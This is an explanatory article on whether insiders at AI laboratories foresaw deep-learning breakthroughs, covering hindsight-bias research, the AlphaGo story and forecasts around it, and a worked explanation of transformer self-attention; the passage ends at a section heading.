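# How well people inside AI laboratories foresaw earlier deep-learning breakthroughs, from AlphaGo to ChatGPT

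## What counts as foreseeing a breakthrough

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which engineers adjust very large networks of numbers until the output fits a set of examples. Between 2016 and 2022, a few company laboratories used it to produce results that changed the field. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design underneath today's chatbots. In 2020, OpenAI showed with GPT-3 how much a text-predicting program improves with size. It then used human ratings to turn such programs into assistants that follow instructions, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. How well people inside the laboratories foresaw these results matters because laboratory leaders now ask governments and the public to act on what they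 expect next.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "powerful AI" could be one to two years away, though it could also be considerably further out. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to work alone on a task for days or weeks. Outsiders can check his claim that AI systems have improved steadily for about a decade as developers used more computing power. He also cited the share of Anthropic's code that AI now writes, five years of progress seen from within the company, and "how even the next few months of models are shaping up", which outsiders cannot check.

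Anthropic again drew on inside knowledge in June 2026, when it based *When AI builds itself* partly on "previously unreported data from within Anthropic". It reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's new code as of May. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. The company wrote that if the trend in public tests holds, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. Scientific American covered the doubters in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, and some computer scientists argue that insiders' forecasts deserve no special deference.

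### The technology in brief

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps that turns an input, such as a sentence or a board position, into an output, such as the next word or the next move. The steps use millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which are set by training rather than by hand. In training, a computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a network, and developers spend money on chips and electricity to get it.

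A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. Predicting varied writing well requires a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and something like reasoning, which is why these models can also answer questions. For several years developers improved them mainly by scaling. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor write in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that this "merely" required making the data, the model and the compute bigger, with no new algorithm. Forecasters can predict this kind of progress by extending a trend on a graph, but that method can't predict an idea nobody has had yet.

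In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives scores instead of being shown the right answers, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The method suits games because they have clear scores. About a decade ago, it did so well on Atari video games that many researchers hoped it would lead to general AI. Narayanan and colleagues recall that the techniques of the time did not work beyond narrow domains such as games.

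### Insiders and what they can foresee

An insider is someone with access to unpublished results. Members of the team doing the work are insiders in the full sense. The laboratory's leaders are less so, since they see summaries and budgets. Researchers at a rival laboratory are insiders only loosely, because they have their own unpublished results on similar methods but can't see the competitor's. The same event can surprise one of these groups and not another.

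Whether a company foresaw a result depends on which people in the company are meant, as an invented example from medicine shows. Suppose a company is testing a pill against migraine. In March the trial statistician opens the data and finds that the pill halves the number of attacks, as her team had expected. The board had set money aside in case the trial failed, and it is astonished when it hears the news in April. Chemists at a rival firm read the published paper in September. The result doesn't surprise them, because their own version of the pill had already begun to help patients, but they hadn't known that another company was ahead of them.

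The pill also shows that there are several things to foresee. Years before the trial, its inventors wrote that it would halve attacks, and it did. That is foresight of capability, an expectation that a system (or a drug) will be able to do a given thing. They expected approval in 2016 and got it in 2017, which is decent foresight of timing. They thought of the pill as one more painkiller, but its mechanism led other firms to a family of new medicines. So they lacked foresight of significance, an expectation of how much a result will change research or technology. The company also lacked foresight of reception, which concerns how the public and the market respond. It planned for 300,000 patients in the first year, and three million asked for the pill.

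Being close to the work probably helps more with some of these four than with others. Insiders see evidence of a system's capability as it accumulates, but evidence about its reception lies largely with people they have never met.

Forecasting a result is also different from already knowing it. A statistician who has seen the data and then announces that a pill will work is reporting a private result, one that an organisation has obtained but not yet published. AI laboratories routinely have private results because they use models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's charts, for example, show the date staff gained access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release date. An employee who wrote between those dates that a much stronger coding model was coming would have been right without foreseeing anything. Narayanan and colleagues estimate that such access gives a lead of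 a few months at most.

The same employee could still have forecast how the public would receive the model, or what its successor would do. Amodei's essay mixes observation with forecasting. His remark about the next few months of models probably rests in part on systems Anthropic already had, while his estimate of one to two years is a forecast.

### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence of foresight is a dated document, such as a paper, memo, email or recorded bet, written before its author knew the outcome. An email written beforehand still qualifies if a court publishes it years later. But people write these documents for a purpose, and a pitch to investors will sound surer than its author feels. The most useful documents include a number and a deadline. In a chapter on hindsight, the Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999), the CIA's in-house research centre, said that an analyst's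 past estimate can be checked only if the analyst stated a probability and it is clear whether the event occurred. CIA estimates seldom met both conditions, and casual remarks by AI researchers are unlikely to do better.

A laboratory's spending and staffing are hard to fake, but they reveal less about its expectations than they seem to. A firm that spends \$10 million on a project that would be worth \$1 billion if it succeeded need only believe that the chance of success is better than one in a hundred. In general, spending *C* on a project that would be worth *V* shows only a belief that the probability of success exceeds *C/V*, which is a low bar when *V* is much larger than *C*. A laboratory that buys thousands of chips for a project may think success is likely, or may think only that missing out would be too damaging.

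Contemporaneous evidence consists of dated documents and spending decisions. Public hints, such as a teasing post or a confident aside in an interview, barely qualify. They are dated, but they are so vague that almost any later event will fit them, and the speaker has often already seen the result in private.

Recollections, meaning what participants tell journalists, biographers or courts after the outcome, rank last as evidence. In June 2026, for example, Amodei wrote of the last few years in *Policy on the AI Exponential*: "We could see clearly where the exponential was going". In the same passage he weakened this to a strong suspicion that AI would reshape policy, and conceded that nobody knew exactly what form its effects would take. He may well remember correctly, but only a statement from 2022 or 2023 could establish what he believed then.

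### Hindsight bias and selection

Recollection is weak evidence of foresight because of hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe this as the belief that an event is more predictable after it becomes known than it was before. People may misremember their earlier view, feel that the event was bound to happen, or feel that they knew it all along.

Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published the classic experiment on hindsight in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted it as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave 100 students a passage of about 150 words on the 1814 war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Twenty of them read only the passage. The rest, in four groups of twenty, also read a sentence saying how the war ended. Each group read a different ending, so three of the four groups read a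 false one. All the students then judged, from the facts in the passage, how probable each ending had been.

| Ending | Mean probability from the group that read no ending | Mean probability from the group that read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (what happened) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

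Fischhoff ran the test six times, with four different stories. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read an ending rated it likelier than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average, which roughly doubled its odds. Students who read, falsely, that the Gurkas had won also found that victory more predictable, so the effect cannot simply come from a true ending helping readers to interpret the facts correctly. Reading an ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 4.28 out of 7 for relevance among students who had read no ending, and 5.78 among those who had read of a British victory. Similarly, a researcher who recalls one early experiment as the moment when everything became clear may be giving it more weight because of what happened later.

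When Fischhoff asked another class to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, the gap barely closed (9.2 points).

The companion study *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) is closer to the case of the laboratories because it tested people's memory of their own forecasts. Students in Israel put probabilities on fifteen possible outcomes of each of President Nixon's 1972 trips, to China and to the Soviet Union. The researchers later asked them, without warning, to reproduce their original numbers. For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The bias was weaker for events that had not happened. Participants in an AI breakthrough usually tell their story years later, when their reputations are tied to it.

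Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) pooled 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found a small overall effect (a correlation of .17). Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. In the experiment behind *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people first judged an outcome 58.85% likely in hindsight, then 49.22% likely when the researchers asked them to judge it in foresight, which suggests that the bias is partly reversible.

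Because people tend to remember foreseeing more than they did, an insider who remembers being surprised is usually better evidence than one who remembers having known, although some may exaggerate their surprise to tell a better story. The CIA chapter suggests also asking whether the opposite outcome would have looked predictable from the same information. A memo that calls a project "potentially huge" seems like a correct forecast if the project succeeds, and nobody looks for it if the project fails.

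That last problem is selection, and a good archive does not solve it. If 200 researchers each guess blindly which of twenty lines of work will produce the next breakthrough, about ten will be right. A decade later, those ten can show genuine, dated emails, while the other 190 have no reason to mention theirs. The remedy is to count every forecast a person or laboratory made, including the wrong ones. Narayanan and colleagues suggested a systematic analysis of this kind, covering ten years of predictions by prominent industry insiders.

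The five events are a biased sample because all of them were successes. They can show how often insiders expected the breakthroughs that happened, but a reader of Amodei's essay needs to know how often insiders were right when they predicted one. Self-driving cars, about which industry leaders were too optimistic for most of a decade, would count towards that rate but are not among the five.

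## AlphaGo, 2014 to 2016

People had been guessing for years when a computer would beat the best human Go players, so there are dated forecasts to compare with AlphaGo's win. DeepMind also kept its first big result secret for more than three months, which helps separate what its staff predicted from what they already knew.

### Why Go was hard

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, trying to capture each other's stones and surround the most space. A program that could follow every possible game to its end would play perfectly. If a player has about *b* legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about *d* turns, there are about *b* to the power *d* possible games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the Nature paper in which DeepMind introduced AlphaGo, gives *b* as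 about 35 and *d* as about 80 for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. By those figures, the number of possible games has about 124 digits in chess and about 360 in Go.

Chess programs can't search every possible continuation, so they look some moves ahead and score the resulting position with a formula. By 1997 this was good enough to beat the world champion. Nobody had found a formula that worked for Go, because the worth of a stone depends on shapes across the whole board. Even professionals find it hard to say who is ahead. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, told Byford in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future* that a commentator of the highest professional rank had struggled to count the score during AlphaGo's first game in Seoul.

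From about 2006, the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search. They judged a position by playing the game out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and counting how often each side won. They then spent more time on the moves that had done well. These programs reached strong amateur level.

### How AlphaGo worked

DeepMind kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network. A policy network proposes likely moves, so the search can ignore most of the 250 or so available. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can stop well before the end of the game. Silver and colleagues trained the networks in three stages.

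The team first trained a network to imitate expert players. It showed the network 30 million positions from games on an online Go server and adjusted the parameters each time to make the human player's move more probable. On positions it had never seen, the network then picked the expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other group. The team also trained a much cruder policy that matched the expert only 24.2% of the time but chose a move in 2 microseconds instead of 3 milliseconds.

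The second stage was reinforcement learning. The team copied the first network and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself, chosen at random so that it would not learn to beat only one opponent. Each game produced a score of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and training made the network more likely to play the moves from games it won and less likely to play those from games it lost. The new network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. Earlier networks trained only on human games had won 11% of their games against Pachi.

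The third stage produced the value network. The obvious method, training it on complete human games, failed because the network memorised them. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network could do well by recognising the game. Its mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and result) was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the second-stage network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on a single position from each. This made the two errors almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. The value network was nearly as accurate as playing a position out many times with the second-stage network, and it used 15,000 times less computation.

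During a match, the program combined all this in a search that repeats the same steps over and over:

1. From the current position, it follows the moves with the highest value of *Q* + *u*. *Q* is the average result so far of searches through that move, and *u* is a bonus proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*). *P* is the probability that the policy network gave the move, and *N* is how often the search has already tried it.
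2. When it reaches a new position, the value network estimates the winner, and the crude fast policy also plays the position out to the end. The program averages the two verdicts.
3. It updates *Q* and *N* for every move along the path, and starts again.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often. To see what the bonus does, suppose the policy network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.4, and the bonus is exactly *P* / (1 + *N*). The search has tried A nine times, with an average result of 0.50, and B once, with a result of 0.40. A scores 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.56 and B scores 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60, so the search tries B again. If B's average stays at 0.40, its bonus falls to 0.13 and its score to 0.53, so the search returns to A.

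AlphaGo's developers could not predict which components would work well together. The network trained by reinforcement learning was a stronger player than the one trained to imitate human moves, yet AlphaGo played better when its search used the imitation network's suggestions. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people consider a varied set of good moves, while reinforcement learning settles on a single best one.

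Running on one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. When the team gave the opponents four free moves at the start, it still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. A version that ran across many machines, with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), beat the single-machine version 77% of the time. In October 2015, the multi-machine version beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none.

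### Was the win a decade early?

Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought such a feat "at least a decade away". Silver and Hassabis (2016) put it more strongly in *AlphaGo*, the announcement on Google's research blog: "Experts predicted it would be at least another 10 years". In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) still wrote that AlphaGo had arrived a decade before many experts thought possible.

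The Nature paper cites three publications, from 2000, 2002 and 2014, for its claim that the feat was thought to be at least ten years away. That forecast was correct if made in 2000 or 2002, since the feat happened in 2015. That leaves the 2014 publication, a Wired article in which Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, estimated how long it would be before a machine won without a handicap. Google DeepMind (2016) quoted his answer in its press material for the Seoul match: "I think maybe ten years". He had added, "But I do not like to make predictions."

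In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also wrote that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at their recent pace. Two shorter forecasts appear in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay that the policy researcher Miles Brundage published on the eve of the Seoul match in 2016.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
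| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | Programs overtake the best humans in four years | 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone | 2014 | A win without handicap in "maybe ten years" | About 2024 |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | 2014 | A win over the world champion in about a decade | About 2024 |
| Michael Bowling, game AI researcher | 2015 | Superhuman play in five years at most | 2020 at the latest |

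AlphaGo beat a professional in October 2015 and one of the world's best players in March 2016. This was about eight years earlier than Coulom and Bostrom had predicted, well within Bowling's limit, and a year later than Yamashita had predicted.

The two good forecasts deserve some skepticism. Brundage is the source for both, and he wrote after the Fan Hui result and said he had long thought Coulom too pessimistic. He was recalling Bowling's five-year forecast from a conversation at a conference. Yamashita had extended a trend line, and Brundage conceded that the trend slowed after 2011, so the same method a few years later would probably have given a later date. Brundage doubted that it would have given ten years or more, but he had not done the calculation.

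Timing also explains part of the spread. Coulom spoke in May 2014. In December, DeepMind published a network that predicted expert moves, and by then a group at the University of Edinburgh had independently done the same. Bowling could have seen both papers before he answered.

The claim that AlphaGo's success came "a decade early" fits the forecast of one leading programmer, who disliked predicting, and the general expectation among Go players. Toby Manning of the British Go Association, who refereed the Fan Hui match, told Nature that players had expected to wait "another 10 years or so", in remarks reprinted in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. Ke Jie, a Chinese professional of the highest rank, also said he had thought it wouldn't happen within ten years. But the claim is a poor summary of what people who studied game-playing AI had said, and Brundage knew of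 no rigorous effort to ask them.

Outsiders mostly lacked the knowledge that DeepMind had begun a large Go project, rather than any knowledge of the science. Computer Go had been the work of very small teams, often one or two people, and a forecaster who extended the trend assumed that this level of effort would continue. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on it, by Brundage's count, and used far more hardware than any earlier Go program had. Brundage reported that a gathering of game AI experts about a year before had agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone similar would speed up progress. They were right, but only DeepMind and its owner knew that the effort had begun.

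### What DeepMind knew, and when

According to Hurley's *Where does AlphaGo go now?*, Google says the DeepMind researchers David Silver and Aja Huang started the project in 2013. Chris Maddison, a student at the University of Toronto, joined in 2014, as did Ilya Sutskever of Google, who later became known for betting on language models. A timeline from the University of Alberta lists their move-prediction paper of December 2014 and the Edinburgh group's work. The team's early network won 11% of its games against Pachi, which was promising for a program that didn't look ahead but far below professional level.

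DeepMind did not disclose its progress during 2015, when the team raised its win rate against Pachi from 11% to 85% and got the value network to work. Once AlphaGo was beating every other program, DeepMind invited Fan Hui to its London office for a private match. Fan and the referee, Manning, both expected Fan to win. AlphaGo won all five formal games, played from 5 to 9 October, but Fan won two of the five informal games, which had less thinking time.

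On 21 October the games author Dario De Toffoli interviewed Hassabis, an old friend from games tournaments (De Toffoli 2015, *Transcript of Demis Hassabis Interview with Dario De Toffoli*). When De Toffoli suggested that there might be a surprise about Go, Hassabis replied, "I think in a few months there will be quite a big surprise." In November the American Go Association reported the remark to its readers as a hint that DeepMind had cracked Go, though it credited the interview to the Royal Society.

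Hassabis had known the result for twelve days when he said this, though readers in November could easily have taken it for a bold prediction. He was forecasting only when the result would come out and how people would take it. Nature received the paper on 11 November and accepted it on 5 January 2016, and DeepMind announced the win on 27 January, so "a few months" was accurate. People were also surprised, including those who wrote Go programs.

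Huang (2016) announced AlphaGo to a mailing list of Go programmers in a message with the same title as the Nature paper, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. The list's readers were insiders only in the loose sense that they wrote their own unpublished programs. Several had been wrong about the method as well as the date. Ingo Althöfer, a mathematician, admitted that almost a year earlier he had advised a colleague against making deep networks a central topic of their research proposal, and called this the worst failure of his mathematical intuition so far. Others had been closer. One member recalled that the previous February another programmer on the list had tried to train a network to predict the winner, which is the idea behind the value network.

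### The odds before Seoul

DeepMind had arranged for AlphaGo to play Lee Sedol of South Korea, whom it described as the top player of the past decade, in five games from 9 to 15 March 2016 for a prize of \$1 million. This time even people inside the company did not know the result in advance.

DeepMind publicly gave AlphaGo even odds of beating Lee. In a list of expected questions in its press material, Google DeepMind stated that it "expects a 50:50 chance", and Hassabis told Byford after the first game that the team had been giving people the same figure. Other remarks sound a little more hopeful. In January Silver said that he had put no money on AlphaGo but that "we'll be very disappointed if we lose". A member of the mailing list reported that Hassabis had called himself quietly confident at a press conference.

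Maddison gave a reason to think DeepMind's uncertainty was real, although even odds also suited the company, since they make for a good contest and spare it embarrassment whatever the result. He explained in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that internal tests had made the team confident in its chances, but that the October games were its only comparison with human strength. The team could measure how often the new AlphaGo beat the old one, but not how much of that gain would carry over to games against a player of Lee's class, because two programs of the same design may share blind spots that neither exposes in the other.

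The latest AlphaGo games that outsiders could study were those against Fan Hui in October. According to Engadget's *Go's world champ expects Google AI to lose its big match*, Lee predicted that he would win 5–0, or 4–1 at worst, though he would not be surprised if the technology beat him within a couple of years. Maddison recalled that professionals who analysed the October games gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10% chance in each game against Lee. If the games were independent, that implies less than a 1% chance of winning the match. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook solved draughts, backed Lee but thought AlphaGo could win "within a year or two". In *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, Kierulf, who had written a Go program, was confident that the October version was weaker than Lee. He expected a much stronger version in March but still thought that Lee would lose a game or two and win the match.

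Most of these people knew what information they lacked. Changhyuk Yoo, who coached the Korean national team, said Lee Sedol would win easily if AlphaGo played as it had in October, but that nobody outside DeepMind knew how much it had improved since. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, was shocked when she first heard of the challenge and assumed that DeepMind had no idea how strong Lee Sedol was. After hearing more about AlphaGo, she revised her estimate to 50%, the same as DeepMind's.

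Some people treated DeepMind's behaviour as evidence. The former champion Changho Lee reasoned that the company would not have issued the challenge unless it thought AlphaGo had a chance. His reasoning is sound, but a challenge is only weak evidence of how high the odds were. The prize was small for Google, and DeepMind's press material mentions a common view that Google would gain overall even if AlphaGo lost.

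Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) collected 1,224 forecasts from 571 people and shows a final figure of 98% for AlphaGo. The question opened on 2 February and closed at 01:00 UTC on 12 March, three hours before the third game, when AlphaGo had already won the first two. The final figure is therefore almost no evidence of what the crowd believed before play began.

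### Brundage's projection

The best forecast published before the match came from Brundage, who had no access to DeepMind's data. He used Elo ratings, which estimate players' strength from their results against each other. A player rated *D* points above an opponent is expected to win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of their games. That is 50% for equal ratings, 79% for a lead of 230 points and 91% for a lead of 400. On the Go server that DeepMind used for comparison, 230 points is roughly one amateur rank.

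Silver and colleagues had published AlphaGo's rating on different amounts of hardware, with two seconds of thinking per move. Brundage noticed how much of its strength came from hardware. The same algorithm rated about 2,200 with one GPU, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, and well over 3,000 with 280 GPUs, which is the difference between a human amateur and a professional. AlphaGo would have far longer to think in Seoul, so he extended the trend to the equivalent of about five minutes a move, which is 150 times as long, or a little over seven doublings. This gave a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's level.

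Brundage admitted that extra hardware might help less at higher levels, but defended his method by saying that "naive models often beat no models!" He also expected DeepMind to have improved the algorithm since October. Given that and Hassabis's apparent confidence, he gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning. So he used a little of the insiders' knowledge at second hand, but most of his argument came from a graph that had been public in Nature since January, and it left him more confident than DeepMind, which was quoting even odds.

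### The match and game four

AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. Lee had named the right score for the wrong player.

After the first game, Hassabis told Byford that AlphaGo was not further along than DeepMind had expected, but "as far as we'd hoped", and that 50-50 was still probably right. Even odds in each remaining game would by then have meant a 69% chance of winning the match, since AlphaGo needed only two of the remaining four games. Even odds in all five games would have given only a 19% chance of a score of 4–1 or better. AlphaGo's 4–1 win suggests that DeepMind's stated odds were too low, though one match can't settle it.

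Outsiders were much further off than insiders. An estimated 5 to 10% chance of winning each game implies that four wins out of five were almost impossible. Insiders did better largely because they had private information about five months of improvement, an advantage they should be expected to have.

In game four, Lee's 78th move wedged a white stone between two black ones and turned the game in his favour. AlphaGo's network had put the chance of anyone playing it at one in ten thousand. Silver cancelled the next day's sightseeing so that the team could look for a fault, but they found none. Ioannis Antonoglou, a team member, later wrote to Hurley that "the bug was that Lee Sedol came up with an ingenuous [sic] move". Silver had foreseen this kind of trouble in January, when he said that humans had "a lot of tricks up their sleeve that we're not able to train against". AlphaGo had played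 its own one-in-ten-thousand move, the 37th of game two, which commentators first took for a mistake but which helped it win.

Silver seems to remember more surprise than the documents support. In 2025 he told Hurley that AlphaGo had come in as "a massive underdog". Go professionals did see it that way, but DeepMind was quoting even odds, and Silver himself had expected to be very disappointed by a loss.

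The public response surprised Hassabis too, although DeepMind had planned live broadcasts and several press conferences. Byford saw him look amazed when he heard that more than 3,300 articles about him had appeared in Korean overnight. "It's quite fun to see something that's a bit esoteric being that popular", Hassabis said.

### What the insiders thought it meant

DeepMind always saw Go as a means to a larger goal, and games as a quick way to test algorithms that would later work elsewhere. TianPan.co (2026), reviewing Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine*, says Hassabis has spent his life trying to build a machine that can understand the universe. In 2016 Hassabis told Byford that learning "from the ground up" was the only way to get to intelligence. Silver and Hassabis hoped AlphaGo's methods could one day help with problems from climate modelling to disease.

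Some of the team's expectations came true quickly. Hassabis said that DeepMind would try to train the program through self-play alone, without human games, and that he thought this was possible. AlphaGo Zero did it in 2017, starting from random moves, and its successor AlphaZero then mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi by the same method. Hassabis had judged correctly what the program could learn to do, though on a problem very similar to the one the team had just solved.

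Hassabis also forecast that phone assistants would improve subtly in two to three years, with "a big step change" in four to five years or more. The step change came with ChatGPT after nearly seven years, which roughly fits his loose forecast. OpenAI built ChatGPT from a network trained to predict text, then used reinforcement learning to shape its answers. The company did not scale up a game-playing system, whose methods had not carried over to broader tasks.

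Brundage saw this limit before the match. He wrote that the field had found "general approaches for building narrow systems". A general system would need to carry what it learned from one task to another, and he thought research on that had yet to have its AlphaGo moment. He also asked whether anyone should be surprised if Google soon announced a fluent personal assistant that had learned from its massive datasets, a question he said he found difficult. Maddison, who was on the AlphaGo team, said that the program "can't even tie its shoelaces" and that the field was at its earliest stages.

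The hope for science has been better fulfilled. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 solved the long-standing problem of predicting a protein's shape, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. In his March 2026 retrospective, Hassabis presents AlphaFold 2 as a consequence of AlphaGo. The link is looser than he suggests, because AlphaFold 2 learned mainly from structures that scientists had already worked out, without self-play or tree search. His stronger example is AlphaProof, which he calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. It combined AlphaZero's learning and search with language models and helped reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He also says that the latest Gemini models, Google's general-purpose systems, use some AlphaGo techniques. So game-playing reinforcement learning did become part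 of more general systems, but only after language models had supplied the breadth it lacked.

Hassabis now writes that he knew "the moment we won the match in Seoul" that the technology was ready for science. He was more tentative in 2016. In January he and Silver wrote that they hoped the methods could "one day" be extended, and in March he told Byford that it would be "cool if one day" an AI helped to find a new particle. He was also more cautious when he told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that "maybe, looking back on it now", the win had opened the modern era of AI.

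The De Toffoli interview gives the clearest evidence of how much he expected from AlphaGo at the time. Asked how far he had come towards building an intelligent machine, he said that things were going well but that "the full thing" was "many decades away". He already knew that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, which hardly anyone else did. By March 2026 he was writing that the same goal was "on the horizon". If he is right now, then in October 2015 he greatly underestimated how soon it would come, despite being the person best placed to judge AlphaGo.

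## The transformer paper, 2014 to 2017

People argued for years about when a program would beat a Go champion, but machine translation had no comparable milestone, and nobody could predict the success of a network design that no one had yet thought of. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and is some of the best evidence of what its inventors expected. A few other documents survive from 2017, but most of the remaining evidence is what the eight authors said years later, when nearly all of them were running companies built on the design.

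### The trouble with recurrent networks

By the mid-2010s, the best programs for translating text were recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and, after each word, updates a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. A widely used kind, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), dates from 1997 and has extra parameters that control what the summary keeps and what it drops.

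One problem was that recurrent networks have more difficulty learning the connection between two related words when more steps separate them. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, the post that presented the design on Google's research blog, gave the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". The meaning of "bank" is unclear until the last word, which a recurrent network reads four steps later.

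The other problem was speed. A recurrent network can't process the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, but a GPU is fast only when it does many calculations at once. Engineers kept GPUs busy by processing many sentences at once, but longer sentences filled the chip's memory sooner. Noam Shazeer, a veteran Google engineer and one of the paper's authors, explained in The Batch's *AI Transformed* that the problem arises because chips do arithmetic quickly but move data slowly. A program that multiplies a single vector (a list of numbers) by a table of parameters spends 99% of its time fetching the table from memory.

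Other groups had seen the same problem. ByteNet and ConvS2S, two competing designs, combined neighbouring words in layers and could process a whole sentence at once, but the number of steps needed to connect two words still grew with the distance between them. Translation programs also had a partial remedy called attention, which let the network use the whole source sentence as it produced each word of the translation. Almost everyone added attention to a recurrent network, but the transformer team used it without one.

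### Self-attention step by step

Self-attention lets every word in a text draw directly on every other word. The network first represents each word as a vector, with 512 numbers in the paper's standard model. It multiplies that vector by three tables of learned parameters to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The query describes the information that would help interpret the word, the key describes the information available from the word, and the value is that information itself. The query is like a reader's request in a library, the key like the label on a book's spine, and the value like the contents of the book.

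Take the sentence "Rivers erode banks", and suppose for simplicity that each query and key has only two numbers. The query for "banks" is (2, 1). The network computes a new vector for "banks" in four steps:

1. It multiplies the query by each word's key, number by number, and adds up the results. For "rivers", whose key is (2, 0), this gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4.
2. It divides each score by √*d*ₖ, where *d*ₖ is how many numbers a key has. Here that is √2, or about 1.41.
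3. It turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, which raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The weights are then all positive and add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each word's value by its weight and adds up the results.

| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by √2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rivers | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 0.73 | (10, 0) |
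| erode | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.09 | (2, 0) |
| banks | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.18 | (5, 5) |

Suppose the first number in each value stands for a connection with water and the second for a connection with money. "Banks" alone has the value (5, 5), so it could mean either kind of bank. The weighted sum is about (8.4, 0.9), which suggests river banks. In a real network, single numbers rarely have such a clear meaning.

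The network does this for all the words together. It stacks the queries as the rows of a table *Q*, and the keys and values as the rows of *K* and *V*, so that the whole operation fits in one formula:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

*QK*ᵀ multiplies every query by every key, which gives nine scores for a three-word sentence. The small T swaps the rows and columns of *K* so that the multiplication works.

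Training can fail without the division by √*d*ₖ. If the numbers in the queries and keys are random, with a typical size of 1, then a score that sums 64 of their products has a typical size of √64 = 8. A word that scores 8 points more than another gets about 3,000 times the weight, so softmax gives almost all the weight to one word. Small changes to the parameters then barely change the output, so the network learns little. Dividing the scores by 8 reduces the ratio to about 2.7.

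Vaswani and colleagues ran eight of these calculations side by side, each with its own parameters, and called each one a head. Different heads learned different jobs, such as linking "its" to the noun it stands for, and a version with only one head translated noticeably worse. A weighted sum ignores word order, so on its own it would produce the same vectors for "rivers erode banks" and "banks erode rivers". To mark each word's position, the team added a pattern of sine and cosine waves to its vector. In each layer, a small ordinary network processes each word separately after the heads have run. The full model uses one stack of six layers to read the source sentence and another to write the translation. The second stack gives later words a weight of zero so that, in training, the model can't use the words it is meant to predict.

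### Why the design suits parallel hardware

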